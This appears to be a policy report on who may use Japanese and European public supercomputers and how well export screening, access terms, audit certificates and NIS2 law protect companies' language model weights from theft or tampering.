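According to ABCI's *“Deemed Export” Control*, all users have had to declare their status since the 2023 financial year. Most do it themselves by choosing "Applicable" or "Not applicable" in the portal. Anyone in a specified category goes through the same review as a non-resident and has to repeat it every year.

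The review form asks whether the user's organisations are in listed countries, belong to the military or appear on a government list of organisations suspected of helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. A later version of the ABCI checklist extends the question about military ties to organisations that give the user financial benefits. It also asks whether the user will do work such as nuclear research or, for a military client, rocket development. The University of Tsukuba's *Application for security export control* (2025) has similar questions, including one about rockets with a range of 300 km or more.

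These questions are about what someone might do with the computer, not about stealing other users' files. Screening may still discourage a spy, but its designers were trying to keep foreign weapons programmes from using Japanese technology. A centre should not count it as protection designed for model weights.

### What Fugaku records about its users

RIKEN collects much more information about Fugaku users. Researchers who use Japan's shared academic computers have an HPCI-ID, an identifier that works across participating centres. If a holder does not use Fugaku, RIKEN R-CCS keeps only the ID, an e-mail address, a verification code and the date of the identity check.

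A Fugaku user's record is far longer. Under rules last revised in October 2024, it includes when the user entered and left Japan, when they moved to their present home and whether they have lived in the country for six months. It also includes any specified category they were judged to belong to, and why.

| Item | Fugaku | ABCI, 2024 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | The centre takes a copy | The employer checks it; the centre gets a copy only if the user applies directly |
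| Length of residence | Dates recorded | The applicant confirms whether each user is a resident |
| Military ties | User, household members, institution and collaborators | The organisations of users in groups that include non-residents |
| Past conduct relevant to export control | Any information the centre has obtained | Not on the form |

This information lets RIKEN make a more careful judgement. Asking about relatives makes some sense, because a government can put pressure on a researcher through family at home. But the centre then has to protect the answers. The Fugaku intruders reached the login system's user records, and a file linking a researcher to a relative in the armed forces would be valuable to the intelligence services the rules are meant to guard against. ABCI's approach puts less information in one place where it could be stolen, but it relies on employers to do the checks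 properly.

### Who may use EuroHPC machines

The EuroHPC regulation, adopted in 2021, generally reserves the Joint Undertaking's computing time for users who live or are established in an EU country or in a country associated with the EU's research or digital programmes. A university in Norway can therefore qualify. EuroHPC's governing board can make exceptions where they serve the Union's interests, and international agreements can also widen access. Each country sets its own policy for its national share of a machine's time.

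The rule is based on location rather than citizenship, so a Brazilian employed at a Spanish university meets it, while a Spaniard employed in Brazil normally does not. A company from outside these countries cannot simply apply from its head office. The regulation is stricter for suppliers, and allows EuroHPC to exclude, on security grounds, companies controlled from outside the Union. The EU amended the regulation in 2024 to add centres called AI factories, and in January 2026 to add much larger "gigafactories". The 2026 changes mainly concern who may finance, build and run the gigafactories.

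EU export law also covers sending listed technology out of the Union electronically, but it has no general equivalent of Japan's deemed export rule. A university does not usually need a licence to let a foreign employee log in from its own campus, but it may need one to give access to someone in another country.

Sanctions apply on top of these rules. EU asset freezes forbid making economic resources, which could plausibly include computing time, available to listed people and organisations. Since 2022 the EU has also barred Russian bodies that are more than half publicly owned from receiving support under its programmes. Most such measures target particular people or institutions, but a 2016 UN resolution requires states to prevent specialised training of North Korean nationals in fields that include advanced computer simulation.

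### A researcher who moves from Riga to Tokyo

Suppose an Indian computational linguist at a university in Riga joins a language model project on LUMI. Her university confirms her identity and the project lead invites her. Under EuroHPC's location rule, she has the same standing as her Latvian colleagues, and her citizenship matters only if a sanction applies.

In April 2026 she takes a paid post at the Institute of Science Tokyo and joins the Swallow team, becoming a resident as soon as she starts work. How ABCI's screening rules then apply to her depends on her other ties.

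| Her situation in Tokyo | What ABCI requires |
|---|---|
| No other ties | A declaration in the portal |
| An unpaid affiliation with the university in Riga | The non-resident checklist |
| A trip home to India while she is using ABCI | The non-resident checklist |
| A paid contract that she keeps in Riga | Export-control review every year, unless her Tokyo employer's instructions take priority |
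| A student place instead of a job | Treatment as a non-resident for her first six months |

Her Latvian contract therefore causes her more trouble than her Indian passport. A Japanese colleague with the same contract would fall into the same category, but only foreigners have to report a planned trip home.

When ABCI's services for the new financial year began on 30 April, existing groups could not add non-residents or people in specified categories "for the time being" (ABCI, 2026). ABCI's news page said applications for such users would open on 30 June, including for new groups (ABCI, 2026). If she had kept her Riga contract, she might also have waited two months for the review to start.

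She may also need an account on TSUBAME, her new university's own supercomputer. Swallow LLM's *GPT OSS Swallow 20B RL v0.1* credits both ABCI and TSUBAME. The Institute of Science Tokyo tells all foreigners except permanent residents to consult its export-control office before applying for a TSUBAME account, so her nationality alone is enough to require this step. Someone in Riga also has to remember to remove her from the LUMI project, or her old key may keep working from Tokyo.

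### The case for screening

A Japanese centre has to screen its users whether or not it thinks screening works. A university that skipped screening and provided controlled technology could face penalties, and its other foreign researchers would probably suffer from the restrictions that followed.

Governments also seek research through people with legitimate access. In 2023 Japanese police arrested a Chinese researcher at AIST itself, on suspicion of e-mailing data on fluorine compounds to a company in China, and a Tokyo court convicted him in 2025. He had worked in Japan for many years, so the residence test would not have flagged him. Japanese media reported that he also had a post at a Chinese university, a kind of tie that the specified categories now cover. The case supports asking users about contracts and money more than about nationality.

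ABCI groups must apply each year to continue, and the guide tells them to remove people who have graduated or left. LUMI's draft access guide describes no comparable routine. A European centre could adopt ABCI's routine without asking anybody about citizenship.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly call part of the system discriminatory. The specified categories apply to Japanese citizens as well, but that does not justify the question about trips home or TSUBAME's extra step for most foreigners. ABCI's 2024 terms also let AIST Solutions withdraw access without giving a reason, so someone who loses an account may have no way to correct a mistake.

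Projects can lose good people because of delays. A researcher who can work on LUMI within days may not want to wait months in Tokyo, and the ABCI portal may also deter some because it is available only in Japanese. AIST and RIKEN do not appear to have published how many applicants they refuse or how long reviews take, so it is hard to tell whether projects lose many people this way.

There is also little evidence that nationality predicts theft. Nobody has publicly identified the intruders of 2020 or those at Fugaku, and individual convictions are weak evidence of how common theft is in any group. Nationality would be a poor filter even if the link were strong. Suppose a centre has 3,000 users, 600 of them foreign, and that one foreigner in 10,000 would steal a model, compared with one local user in 100,000. Foreigners would make up about 70% of the expected thieves, but a centre that treated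 all 600 as suspects would almost certainly be wrong about at least 599 of them. Ties such as a second employer narrow the group considerably, but only if people declare them, and someone a government has sent to steal a model presumably won't.

Defenders of the declarations say that a false one at least gives the centre grounds to act later, and that a spy has to keep up the lie. Neither does much to protect model weights, because a thief needs to copy them only once.

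Screening applicants does not stop an intruder who steals an account or gets in without one. The Fugaku intruders came in through a public web page and needed no account, although RIKEN had one of the most thorough screening systems of any academic centre. On ABCI, a thief with a screened user's unprotected key would be treated as that user, who has already passed screening. Requiring a one-time code at the access server would probably protect unreleased weights better than adding any question to the application form.

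## Companies that train models on MareNostrum 5 and other public machines

A European start-up can train a language model on a public supercomputer free of charge, and the access routes for companies generally do not require it to publish the weights. Keeping the weights secret is harder, because computing centres promise users little protection in their terms of use and rule out most compensation.

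### Three routes onto the machines

EuroHPC admits companies through its AI Factories, which combine a supercomputer with training, data and technical advice. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) lists 19 of them, including one at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), which runs MareNostrum 5. Companies can apply through three routes, described below using EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) and *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* and, for the largest route, a copy of the official call in the grants database Granted, *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*.

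| Route | Size | Duration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small, for tests and beginners | 1 to 3 months | Within 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | Within 4 working days |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 GPU-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | Within 10 working days of a cut-off date, two of which fall in most months |

Training TildeOpen took about 750 GPU-hours per billion tokens. At that rate, a Fast Lane allocation covers about 67 billion tokens, which is too few to train such a model from scratch but plenty to adapt one to a customer's needs.

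On MareNostrum 5, a Large Scale project can request up to 4,644,864 GPU-hours in total and 339,000 a month. Using the full amount at that rate would take almost 14 months, but the longest allocation is 12. The practical maximum is therefore about 4.1 million GPU-hours, equivalent to some 460 GPUs running all year. However, Granted carries a notice that MareNostrum and LUMI's GPU section are closed to new allocations because of exceptionally high demand. A company may have to use whichever machine has room and accept that machine's login rules and terms of use.

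Small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, get free computing time for innovation under EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025). The access routes for industry can use up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of computing time. That share is at most half of a large machine like MareNostrum 5, so these routes get at most 15% of the machine's total time. Larger companies, and companies whose uses do not qualify for free time, pay by the hour, according to the OECD.

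EuroHPC set out its approach to paid use in a policy presentation published by ENCCS (2021), Sweden's supercomputing competence centre. It would charge prices comparable to the market's so that public machines would not undercut commercial providers. Paying customers could use the machines only for civilian purposes, which ruled out building a model for an army.

BSC AI Factory's *HPC Access* suggests the free Fast Lane for early products and pilot deployments, but allocations last at most three months, after which the company has to move its service elsewhere. The same page describes separate national routes to MareNostrum 5 for Spanish, Portuguese and Turkish users, so two companies on the machine may have gained access under different rules.

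Quick admission helps honest start-ups, but it also adds users to the machine. BSC AI Factory (2025) expected up to 2,000 users by 2027 and planned to check applicants' eligibility and maturity. EuroHPC assesses eligibility and technical needs for a Playground application in two working days, which leaves little time to find out who is behind a newly registered company. An attacker who wanted an ordinary account to exploit a kernel flaw like Copy Fail might find it easier to set up a small company than to steal somebody's key.

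### What a company has to publish

EuroHPC JU requires AI Factory users to acknowledge the machine in related publications, contribute to events that publicise the work, and submit a report when their allocation ends. A company can meet these three obligations without releasing its model's weights, though particular calls can add conditions. It should find out who will read the report before describing its data or training settings in detail, because a competitor could use those details without access to the model.

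For the research routes, by contrast, EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* ties general eligibility to open science, meaning that users make their results openly available. Companies can use the research route for AI if they take part in an EU-funded research project. The same company could therefore train one model that it may keep and another whose results it must share, perhaps on the same machine in the same month. It should decide which project a model belongs to before training starts, because building a private model on a checkpoint from a research project could lead to a dispute.

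### What the centre promises in return

EuroHPC refers applicants to its access policy and terms of reference, and the centre that runs the machine can set further terms for the people who log in. One example is the access policy of CINECA (2024), the Italian centre that runs Leonardo, though this policy does not bind the Barcelona centre.

Under its policy, CINECA "will endeavour to protect the confidentiality" of stored information. This commits it only to trying, and the policy includes no measures, such as encryption or separate storage, by which a company could judge the attempt. CINECA and any third party it authorises, which could plausibly include a maintenance contractor, may use the information for administration, operations, monitoring and security. Users must report a suspected breach immediately, but the policy does not commit CINECA to telling them about one.

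Under CINECA's policy, data "are property of the User", and the centre claims no rights in what people produce on its machines. But the policy defines the user as the individual who has access, not the employer. A company should therefore make sure that its contracts with employees and any university partners state who owns the weights. Otherwise, an engineer who leaves with a checkpoint could cite CINECA's terms to claim ownership of it.

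People use the machine at their own risk, and CINECA excludes liability as far as the law allows. Users are liable for damage they cause by breaking the rules, except through simple negligence. The terms of the Galician centre CESGA, which EuroHPC has since chosen to host an AI Factory, were more explicit. They exempted the centre and its staff from liability for losses affecting the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of users' data (CESGA, 2020), which covers a model that is stolen, altered or made inaccessible to its owner.

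These exclusions are understandable, because a centre that charges nothing can hardly insure thousands of projects against losses it cannot estimate, and compensation would use public money that could otherwise buy computing time. But the company therefore bears almost all the financial risk of a security failure it can neither prevent nor investigate.

CINECA deletes the data in a user's personal workspace after the username expires, with a month's warning. The policy does not specify exactly how long after expiry this happens, and it does not mention shared project storage, where a team would normally keep its checkpoints. Leaving secret weights on the system longer than necessary is a risk, so a company should delete them as soon as it has verified a copy elsewhere, and ask whether the centre holds backups.

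Language model developers could easily miss another clause, which bars users from loading personal data without CINECA's written authorisation. Users must also report such data so that CINECA can choose a suitable level of security. Text collected from the web nearly always contains names and contact details, so a team that trains on it without asking may be breaking the terms from the start. That would weaken its position if something later went wrong.

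### Tilde, Unbabel and Silo AI

The Large AI Grand Challenge attached conditions to the public computing time it awarded. According to CORDIS, winners had 12 months to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters. ANSA reported that they then had to release the model for non-commercial use or publish their findings.

| Company | Computing time | Model | Released | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
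| Tilde | 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI | TildeOpen, 30B | Weights, for any use | Later versions for customers, if it chooses |
| Unbabel | 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI or Leonardo, plus separate time on MareNostrum 5 | EuroLLM-22B, with partners | Weights, as open source | Its commercial translation systems |
| Silo AI | Time on LUMI, with the University of Turku and others | Poro and Viking | Weights, for any use | Its work for clients |

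TildeOpen has the minimum number of parameters the contest allowed. Its main run used about three quarters of Tilde's computing hours, leaving the rest for tests and failures. The contest would have let Tilde reserve commercial use for itself, but Tilde chose a licence that lets competitors build commercial products on the same model. Tilde keeps only what it adds afterwards, such as customers' data and further training.

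A consortium that included Unbabel, Naver Labs and several universities trained EuroLLM-22B from scratch on MareNostrum 5, according to the University of Edinburgh, one of the partners. The Grand Challenge hours were for LUMI or Leonardo, according to EuroCC, a network of national supercomputing centres, so the time on MareNostrum 5 must have come from another award, probably one of EuroHPC's research calls. A consortium makes it harder to keep a model secret before release, because every partner whose staff work on the checkpoints adds people who can copy them, and each employer has its own rules about laptops and accounts.

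The American chipmaker AMD bought Silo AI in 2024, and the American translation company TransPerfect bought Unbabel a year later. Neither Silo AI nor Unbabel is now likely to count as a small company under EU rules, which generally include the parent's staff and turnover. They would probably have to pay for computing time that an independent start-up gets free.

Another winner, Lingua Custodia, has renamed itself Dragon LLM. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* describes the new model architecture the company developed with time on Leonardo and JUPITER. A company can publish an architecture, which is the design of a model, while keeping the weights private, or do the reverse. The contest allowed either, because it gave winners a choice between a model and findings.

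Its successor is meant to produce a fully open model. In June 2026 the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026)). The contest called for a model with more than 400 billion parameters, according to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*. As with TildeOpen, the main risk to the model's weights is tampering before release.

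### What companies ask for

ETP4HPC's *Industrial Users*, a draft chapter for the research agenda of Europe's supercomputing industry association, describes what a working group of industrial users wants. They want data protected against unauthorised reading and modification at every stage, from its transfer onto the machine to its deletion. They also want separate storage, close monitoring of anything that touches confidential data, and the right to audit the centre and do their own risk assessments. Their lawyers want contracts that cover service levels, intellectual property and liability. Some corporate rules may not be negotiable.

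The group's requests differ greatly from CINECA's terms, and some would not make a machine safer. The group wants dedicated queues or nearly idle nodes set aside for industry, mainly so that companies don't waste expensive software licences while waiting. This would help secrecy only if the centre also kept other users off those nodes. For automated work, some companies may need accounts that don't belong to a particular person. CINECA makes usernames strictly personal, which is sensible because investigators could not easily tell which employee had used a shared account to copy a model.

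Supercomputers also differ from the commercial clouds that companies are used to. *AI Factories* (2025) points out that supercomputers usually provide direct access to nodes through tools like Slurm, without a commercial cloud's isolation between tenants and ready-made services. ABCI's reserved nodes show that a research centre can offer part of this. Private storage, audits and contractual commitments would take staff time for every customer, which is hard to justify for a three-month allocation that brings in no money.

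### What Barcelona's certificate covers

An audit certificate is cheaper, since the centre pays for one inspection and can show everybody the result. Companies often ask for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. BSC has held a certificate under a Spanish counterpart, the national security framework known as ENS. Centro Criptológico Nacional's *Certificación de Conformidad* (2024) records that BSC's public supercomputing, cloud and IT services met the requirements in an audit of May 2024. The issuer is part of Spain's intelligence service, which gives the certificate some credibility.

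However, the systems are in the basic category, the lowest of three. The audit covered 52 measures, and BSC rated all five aspects of security as basic, including confidentiality and integrity. Under Spanish law, this category is for systems where an incident would do only limited harm. That may be fair for most of the research on MareNostrum 5, but a start-up whose main asset is an unreleased model would probably consider the harm from its theft more than limited.

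The certificate was due for renewal on 14 June 2026, so a company applying now should ask for the current one and the list of measures behind it. It should check whether those measures cover the login nodes, the storage and the contractor's access. An ISO 27001 certificate needs the same check, because an organisation chooses which of its systems to include. Neither certificate guarantees compensation if the measures fail. An auditor who reviews procedures every year or two might miss a harmful combination of settings like the one at Fugaku.

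### A machine built for industry

EU law already recognises that companies may need stricter security, and provides for "industrial-grade" supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) describes these machines' requirements for security, confidentiality and data integrity as "more demanding than for a scientific use". The EU pays up to 35% of the purchase price and private partners pay the rest. Applicants had to analyse their users' confidentiality needs and design the machine to meet them. EuroHPC hoped to have such a machine working by the end of 2025.

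EuroHPC JU still does not have an industrial-grade supercomputer. In July 2026, it invited bids for INNOVATE, a supercomputer that CINECA was to host in Bologna for a consortium that includes an insurer, a gas network operator and a motorway company (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Its intended uses included tuning and running language models. By 17 November, the governing board had approved cancelling that tender and launching another for an industrial-grade machine, according to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*. INNOVATE's budget was €11.6 million, enough for perhaps a few hundred GPUs. Even if the new tender succeeds, a company training a large model from scratch will probably have to keep using the research machines.

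### Should public machines serve open results?

The argument for openness is that if taxpayers fund a model's training, other companies and universities should be able to use it. EuroHPC already applies this principle to open science. *Compute for Good*, a set of policy recommendations for EuroHPC, does not go that far but recommends using public computing time to promote beneficial and trustworthy AI. The two takeovers strengthen the argument because anyone in Europe can still use EuroLLM and Poro, whereas whatever Unbabel and Silo AI kept private now belongs to American groups.

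Start-ups can reply that they have no other way to get the computing power. Granted estimates the commercial value of the smallest Large Scale allocation at about $150,000, or $3 per GPU-hour. At that price, Tilde's two million GPU-hours would have cost $6 million, more than 20 times its cash prize of €250,000. Few small companies could raise that much for a model in Latvian or Estonian, and a rule that they must give everything away might deter their existing investors.

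That reply is convincing for the first, long training run but much weaker for further training. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes roughly 750 GPU-hours at TildeOpen's rate, or about $2,250 at the same price. Ten attempts would cost about $22,500, less than many companies spend on a trade fair. Tilde's chief executive has said that fine-tuning needs infrastructure like LUMI, and that may well be true for much larger runs. But a company adapting a model for one bank or ministry could train and publish the base model on a public machine, then do the confidential part on rented hardware, under a contract that gives it reserved nodes and a provider it can hold responsible.

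## NIS2 and German law applied to the Jülich centre

Computing centres promise companies little by contract, but they may have security duties under public law. In the EU, these duties come mainly from NIS2, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Member states must put a directive into national law, and Germany's law came into force on 6 December 2025, almost 14 months after the EU's deadline.

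The German law implementing NIS2 probably applies to Forschungszentrum Jülich, the research centre that hosts JUPITER. If so, Jülich has to manage its security risks and report a serious intrusion to the government within 24 hours. If someone steals a team's model there, the law provides no compensation, and Jülich might not have to warn the team unless the authorities order it to.

### Who has to comply

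Whether NIS2 applies to an organisation depends mainly on its type and size. The directive lists the types in two annexes. The first covers the most critical sectors, such as energy, transport and digital infrastructure, and includes cloud computing and data centre providers. The second adds other sectors, including research.

NIS2 normally covers an organisation of a listed type if it has at least 50 staff, or if its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Organisations in the first annex are "essential entities" if they have at least 250 staff, or a turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. Nearly all the others are "important entities". Research organisations are not in the first annex, so they are normally important entities however many people they employ. A government can move one into the higher category, for example if it is the country's only provider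 of a critical service.

German law calls the upper category "particularly important". The fines below are from the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025), which the Bundestag passed on 13 November.

| | Essential | Important |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A large cloud provider | A research organisation of any size above the minimum |
| Security and reporting duties | Largely the same | Largely the same |
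| Supervision | Authorities can inspect without a particular suspicion | Authorities act on signs of a breach |
| Highest German fine | €10 million, or 2% of worldwide turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million | €7 million, or 1.4% under the same condition |

NIS2 defines a research organisation narrowly, as one whose main aim is to do applied research or experimental development and use the results commercially. The definition excludes educational institutions, but countries may extend their laws to cover them, especially if they do critical research.

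Germany's bill to implement NIS2 left out universities. Plattner (2025), president of the BSI, the federal cybersecurity office, explained the bill to parliament's research committee in *Stellungnahme zum Fachgespräch „Forschungssicherheit“*. The bill would also exclude organisations that mainly do basic research, such as the Max Planck Society. It would cover the Fraunhofer Society, which works closely with industry, and individual members of the other large research organisations. Parliament passed the bill nine days later without changing the definition of the organisations covered.

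If intruders used the same stolen keys at Jülich and at the University of Stuttgart, whose Hawk supercomputer closed in May 2020, perhaps only Jülich would have to report the intrusion to the BSI under this law. KIT in Karlsruhe is even harder to classify because it is both a university and a national research centre.

### Jülich's category

Jülich easily meets the size threshold. According to Forschungszentrum Jülich's job advertisement *Welcome to change*, the centre has around 7,500 staff and belongs to the Helmholtz Association of large German national research centres. The advertisement describes the centre's aims as a digitalised society, a climate-friendly energy system and a resource-conserving economy. These aims are practical, so much of the work is presumably applied research, but it is less obvious that Jülich's primary goal is to exploit the results commercially.

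The directive's preamble, reproduced in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, refers to organisations that devote "the essential part of their activities" to such research. The preamble takes its terms from the Frascati Manual, the OECD's guide to classifying research. The manual helps to separate applied from basic research, but a centre that does both, mostly with public money, still has to decide which is the essential part of its work.

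Jülich seems to think that the rules apply to it. In October 2024 its information security officer, Frank Rinkens, gave a public talk on cyberattacks. According to the announcement in Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *Wissenschaft online* (2024), the centre had to take strict precautions because of NIS2. Germany had no law implementing NIS2 until a year later, and the announcement did not specify a category. Together with Plattner's remark about individual members of the large organisations, the announcement suggests that Jülich is most likely an "important entity" because it does research.

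The Bundestag bill added a condition that the organisation must offer goods or services to others for payment. Jülich probably meets it, because it manages research funding programmes for federal and state governments. The special rules for the federal administration carry no fines and cover authorities and certain public-law bodies. They probably don't apply to Jülich because it is a limited company, although the federal government owns most of it.

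Jülich could still fall into the upper category if JUPITER counted as a cloud service. The directive defines cloud computing as a service that enables on-demand administration of and broad remote access to "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". JUPITER's users do share it and reach it remotely, but they need project approval first and their jobs wait in a queue. A cloud service must also be of a kind that providers normally offer for payment, while Forschungszentrum Jülich's *System Engineer for IT-Security* describes the machines as available to scientists for research.

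The definition of a data centre service is broader and fits a supercomputer hall better. Jülich could argue that selling computing time is a negligible part of its business, which German law allows an organisation to disregard when determining what type of entity it is. That argument weakens as more companies pay to use JUPITER through EuroHPC's AI Factories.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) warns that organisations must work out for themselves whether the law applies to them, since they will not receive an official letter about it. Those covered from the start had three months to register.

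### LUMI, MareNostrum 5 and Alps

Finland's Cybersecurity Act has been in force since April 2025. CSC, the company that runs LUMI, is owned by the Finnish state and universities. Its main business is IT services, so it hardly fits the definition of a research organisation. It is probably an essential entity, because it has several hundred staff and runs a research cloud and data centres. If so, the authorities could inspect it without suspecting a violation, while Jülich, which does much the same work with JUPITER, would be under lighter supervision.

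Cloud and data centre providers must also follow detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in October 2024. These rules are more useful to a model developer than the general text because they require a cloud provider to report a suspected malicious act that compromises the secrecy or integrity of data it handles for the service, even if the service keeps running.

Spain's government approved a draft law in January 2025, but parliament had not passed one by the end of that year. Until it does, the Barcelona centre's duties come mainly from ENS, the national security framework under which it is certified. ENS already requires public bodies to report serious incidents. A new law may not make clear which category the centre belongs to, since it does its own research, runs a computing service and is partly owned by a university. Austria's bill, for example, simply repeats the EU's definition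 of a research organisation (Austrian Parliament, *Anlage 2 zum NISG 2026*, 2025).

Switzerland is outside the EU but has had its own reporting duty for cyberattacks since April 2025. The duty covers universities, and therefore presumably CSCS, which is part of ETH Zurich. The operator must report an attack to the federal cybersecurity office within 24 hours of discovering it, and has 14 days to supply missing details. An operator that ignores an order to report can be fined up to 100,000 francs. Reportable attacks include those that lead to the manipulation or leak of information, so a stolen or altered checkpoint on Alps would probably qualify even if no job stopped.

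### Security measures and suppliers

German law requires security measures in ten areas, including risk analysis, backups and recovery, vulnerability handling, access control, staff training and cryptography. An organisation must document its measures. It has a good deal of freedom in deciding what is enough, because it may consider cost, its own size and the likelihood of an attack.

The wording on multi-factor login is one example of the uncertainty. The directive requires it "where appropriate". In the German text, the equivalent word appears only before emergency communication systems, which suggests a stricter duty to use multi-factor login. But the sentence ends with "within the organisation", so a centre might argue that the duty covers staff but not thousands of outside scientists. Jülich's JURECA course describes SSH login with a key and a permitted address but no login code, and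 it is hard to predict whether the BSI would object.

The German law gives centres even more discretion over cryptography, because it requires only concepts and processes for using it. A centre could make a reasoned decision not to encrypt its parallel file system. The legal institute IGMR criticised an earlier draft of the law for copying the EU's list almost word for word, which left organisations unsure what they had to do.

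The supply-chain duty covers direct suppliers and service providers. The centre has to consider each one's weaknesses, the quality of its products and how securely it develops them. For JUPITER, this should include the companies that built the machine and anyone who maintains it remotely. RIKEN's maintenance contractor at Fugaku would have been worth checking in this way. The volunteers behind a Python package that a user installs are not the centre's direct suppliers, so the duty would probably not have covered the fake torchtriton package or the malicious versions of LiteLLM.

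Plattner had also asked for wider powers to look for vulnerable systems from outside. The final act allows the BSI to check systems reachable from the internet for known flaws and other risks, and requires it to inform those responsible for the systems. These checks appear to cover universities. They might reveal an exposed status page like Fugaku's, but probably not the path behind it into the internal network.

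### Managers and fines

Jülich's directors must implement and oversee the security measures and take training at least every three years. *NIS-2-Directive*, a summary by the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, lists management's liability among the main changes. German law makes directors who cause damage by neglecting these duties liable to their own organisation under the usual rules of company law. Jülich could use this rule to claim against its directors, but a start-up whose model weights leaked from JUPITER could not.

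The BSI can fine an organisation that fails, even through negligence, to take or document the required measures or to report on time. Suffering an intrusion is not an offence in itself. As an important entity, Jülich would probably face a maximum fine of €7 million. The maximum becomes a percentage of turnover only above €500 million, and public grants are unlikely to count as turnover. A fine would largely move public money from a research budget to the treasury, so the directors' personal liability may well have more effect.

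Inspections are also likely to be rare. Blok and Nissing (2026), of the BSI, put the number of organisations newly under its supervision at about 29,500.

### The reporting clock at Fugaku

NIS2 requires an organisation to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification with a first assessment of the damage within 72 hours of becoming aware. The final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. If the incident is still going on at that point, the organisation sends a progress report instead and the final report later.

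RIKEN has no duties under EU law, but its timeline shows how NIS2's reporting deadlines would work. In the table, the deadlines run from 16:33 on 13 November, when RIKEN confirmed the intrusion.

| Step | Deadline | What RIKEN did |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 14 November, 16:33 | Told the education ministry on 13 November at 20:59, after 4 hours 26 minutes |
| Notification | 16 November, 16:33 | Published its first report on 16 November |
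| Final report | 16 December, if the notification went in at the deadline | Gave the ministry's committee a fuller account on 3 December |
| Warning to users | No fixed hour | E-mailed them on 15 November at 16:18, after 47 hours 45 minutes |

On this reading, RIKEN would have met the first deadline easily if the ministry had been the right authority. It may also have met the second, depending on the exact time and on what it sent.

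The result changes if the deadlines run from the suspicious traffic on 12 November. The early warning would then have been due on the 13th, and RIKEN would have missed it if staff had noticed the traffic before 20:59 on the 12th. The 72-hour deadline would have fallen on the 15th, a day before the first report. The directive does not define "aware". According to the preamble to the Commission's rules for cloud providers, an organisation becomes aware when, after a prompt first assessment, it is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred. That supports the later starting point, provided that RIKEN did not take too long to investigate.

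The rules on informing users are much weaker than those on notifying the authorities. Under the directive, an organisation must inform users "without undue delay" where appropriate. RIKEN's delay of 47 hours and 45 minutes would break no fixed limit, though it could fairly be called undue because thieves were holding keys to other institutions. German law is weaker still for research organisations. The BSI can order an organisation to inform its users of a significant incident, but the automatic duty to tell them how to respond to a serious threat covers only certain sectors, such as digital infrastructure and finance, and would not apply to Jülich as a research organisation. EU data protection law may require a separate warning if personal data leaks, but a model's weights are not usually personal data.

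The reports could still help other centres. When an incident affects several EU countries, the authorities must inform the other affected countries where appropriate. In 2020, Jülich's warning reached Edinburgh through the German and British branches of Cray. A formal channel would be more dependable within the EU, but Britain and Switzerland, which also had intrusions that year, would depend on voluntary cooperation.

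### Protecting weights or keeping services running

The directive's definition of an incident covers anything that compromises the secrecy or integrity of stored data, so it certainly includes copying a checkpoint. The duty to report applies only to significant incidents, which are those that cause, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others.

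An attack that shuts JUPITER down for a week clearly passes this test. A thief could copy 60 gigabytes of weights without disrupting any jobs, so whether that theft passes depends on how much it harms the model's owner. The harm could be considerable if the model is a company's unreleased one, but the centre could reasonably conclude that it was small if the model was due for open release the next month. There is a stronger case for treating tampering as significant, because an altered model could harm everyone who later uses it.

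The centre has to make this judgement within hours, usually without knowing how valuable a project's files are. A team with valuable weights should therefore tell the centre in writing, before training starts, what it is storing and what damage a theft or alteration would cause.

On balance, the law does more to keep services running than to protect weights. Multi-factor login, prompt updates and tested backups would also protect a model, and many of the required measures overlap with the lower levels of RAND's scale. But the law does not require the dedicated devices for weights that RAND expects at SL3, and a centre can comply even if all its projects share one file system.

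In October 2025, the BSI, which supports the law, told parliament that the bill could clearly raise security in Germany but did not yet fully match the threat. Plattner adds that nobody has a complete picture of attacks on universities and research institutions, which at the time had no duty to report them to the BSI. Since 2019, the BSI has counted 28 presumed German victims in education and research on the websites where extortionists publish stolen data. This count would not include a centre whose model weights a spy had quietly copied.

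The announcement of Rinkens's talk at Jülich focused more on preparing for an attack than on whether one would happen. Research bodies may find it harder to fund this preparation than to accept that they need it. Plattner describes a 2024 attack on a Berlin university of applied sciences that interrupted important IT projects for up to three months, and reports that vacant posts in the university's computing centre were part of the problem. Universities are exempt from the German law, but a legal duty would not have filled those posts.

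### The amendments proposed in 2026

On 20 January 2026, just over six weeks after Germany's law took effect, the European Commission proposed changes to the directive (Hessel and Schneider, *Cybersecurity*). Its *Proposal for a Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026) presents them as a way to make the rules clearer and easier to follow. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Easing the NIS2 Burden*, expects a narrower scope and adjusted supervision, with the core security duties largely unchanged. The proposal would also introduce some maximum harmonisation, which limits what member states can add to the EU's requirements. They are currently free to set stricter rules. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before the proposal becomes law.

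According to the European Parliament, the proposal would let organisations obtain European certificates to help show they comply. A centre like Jülich could then present the same certificate to the BSI and to every company that asks. As with Barcelona's certificate, a developer would still need to check which systems the audit covered.

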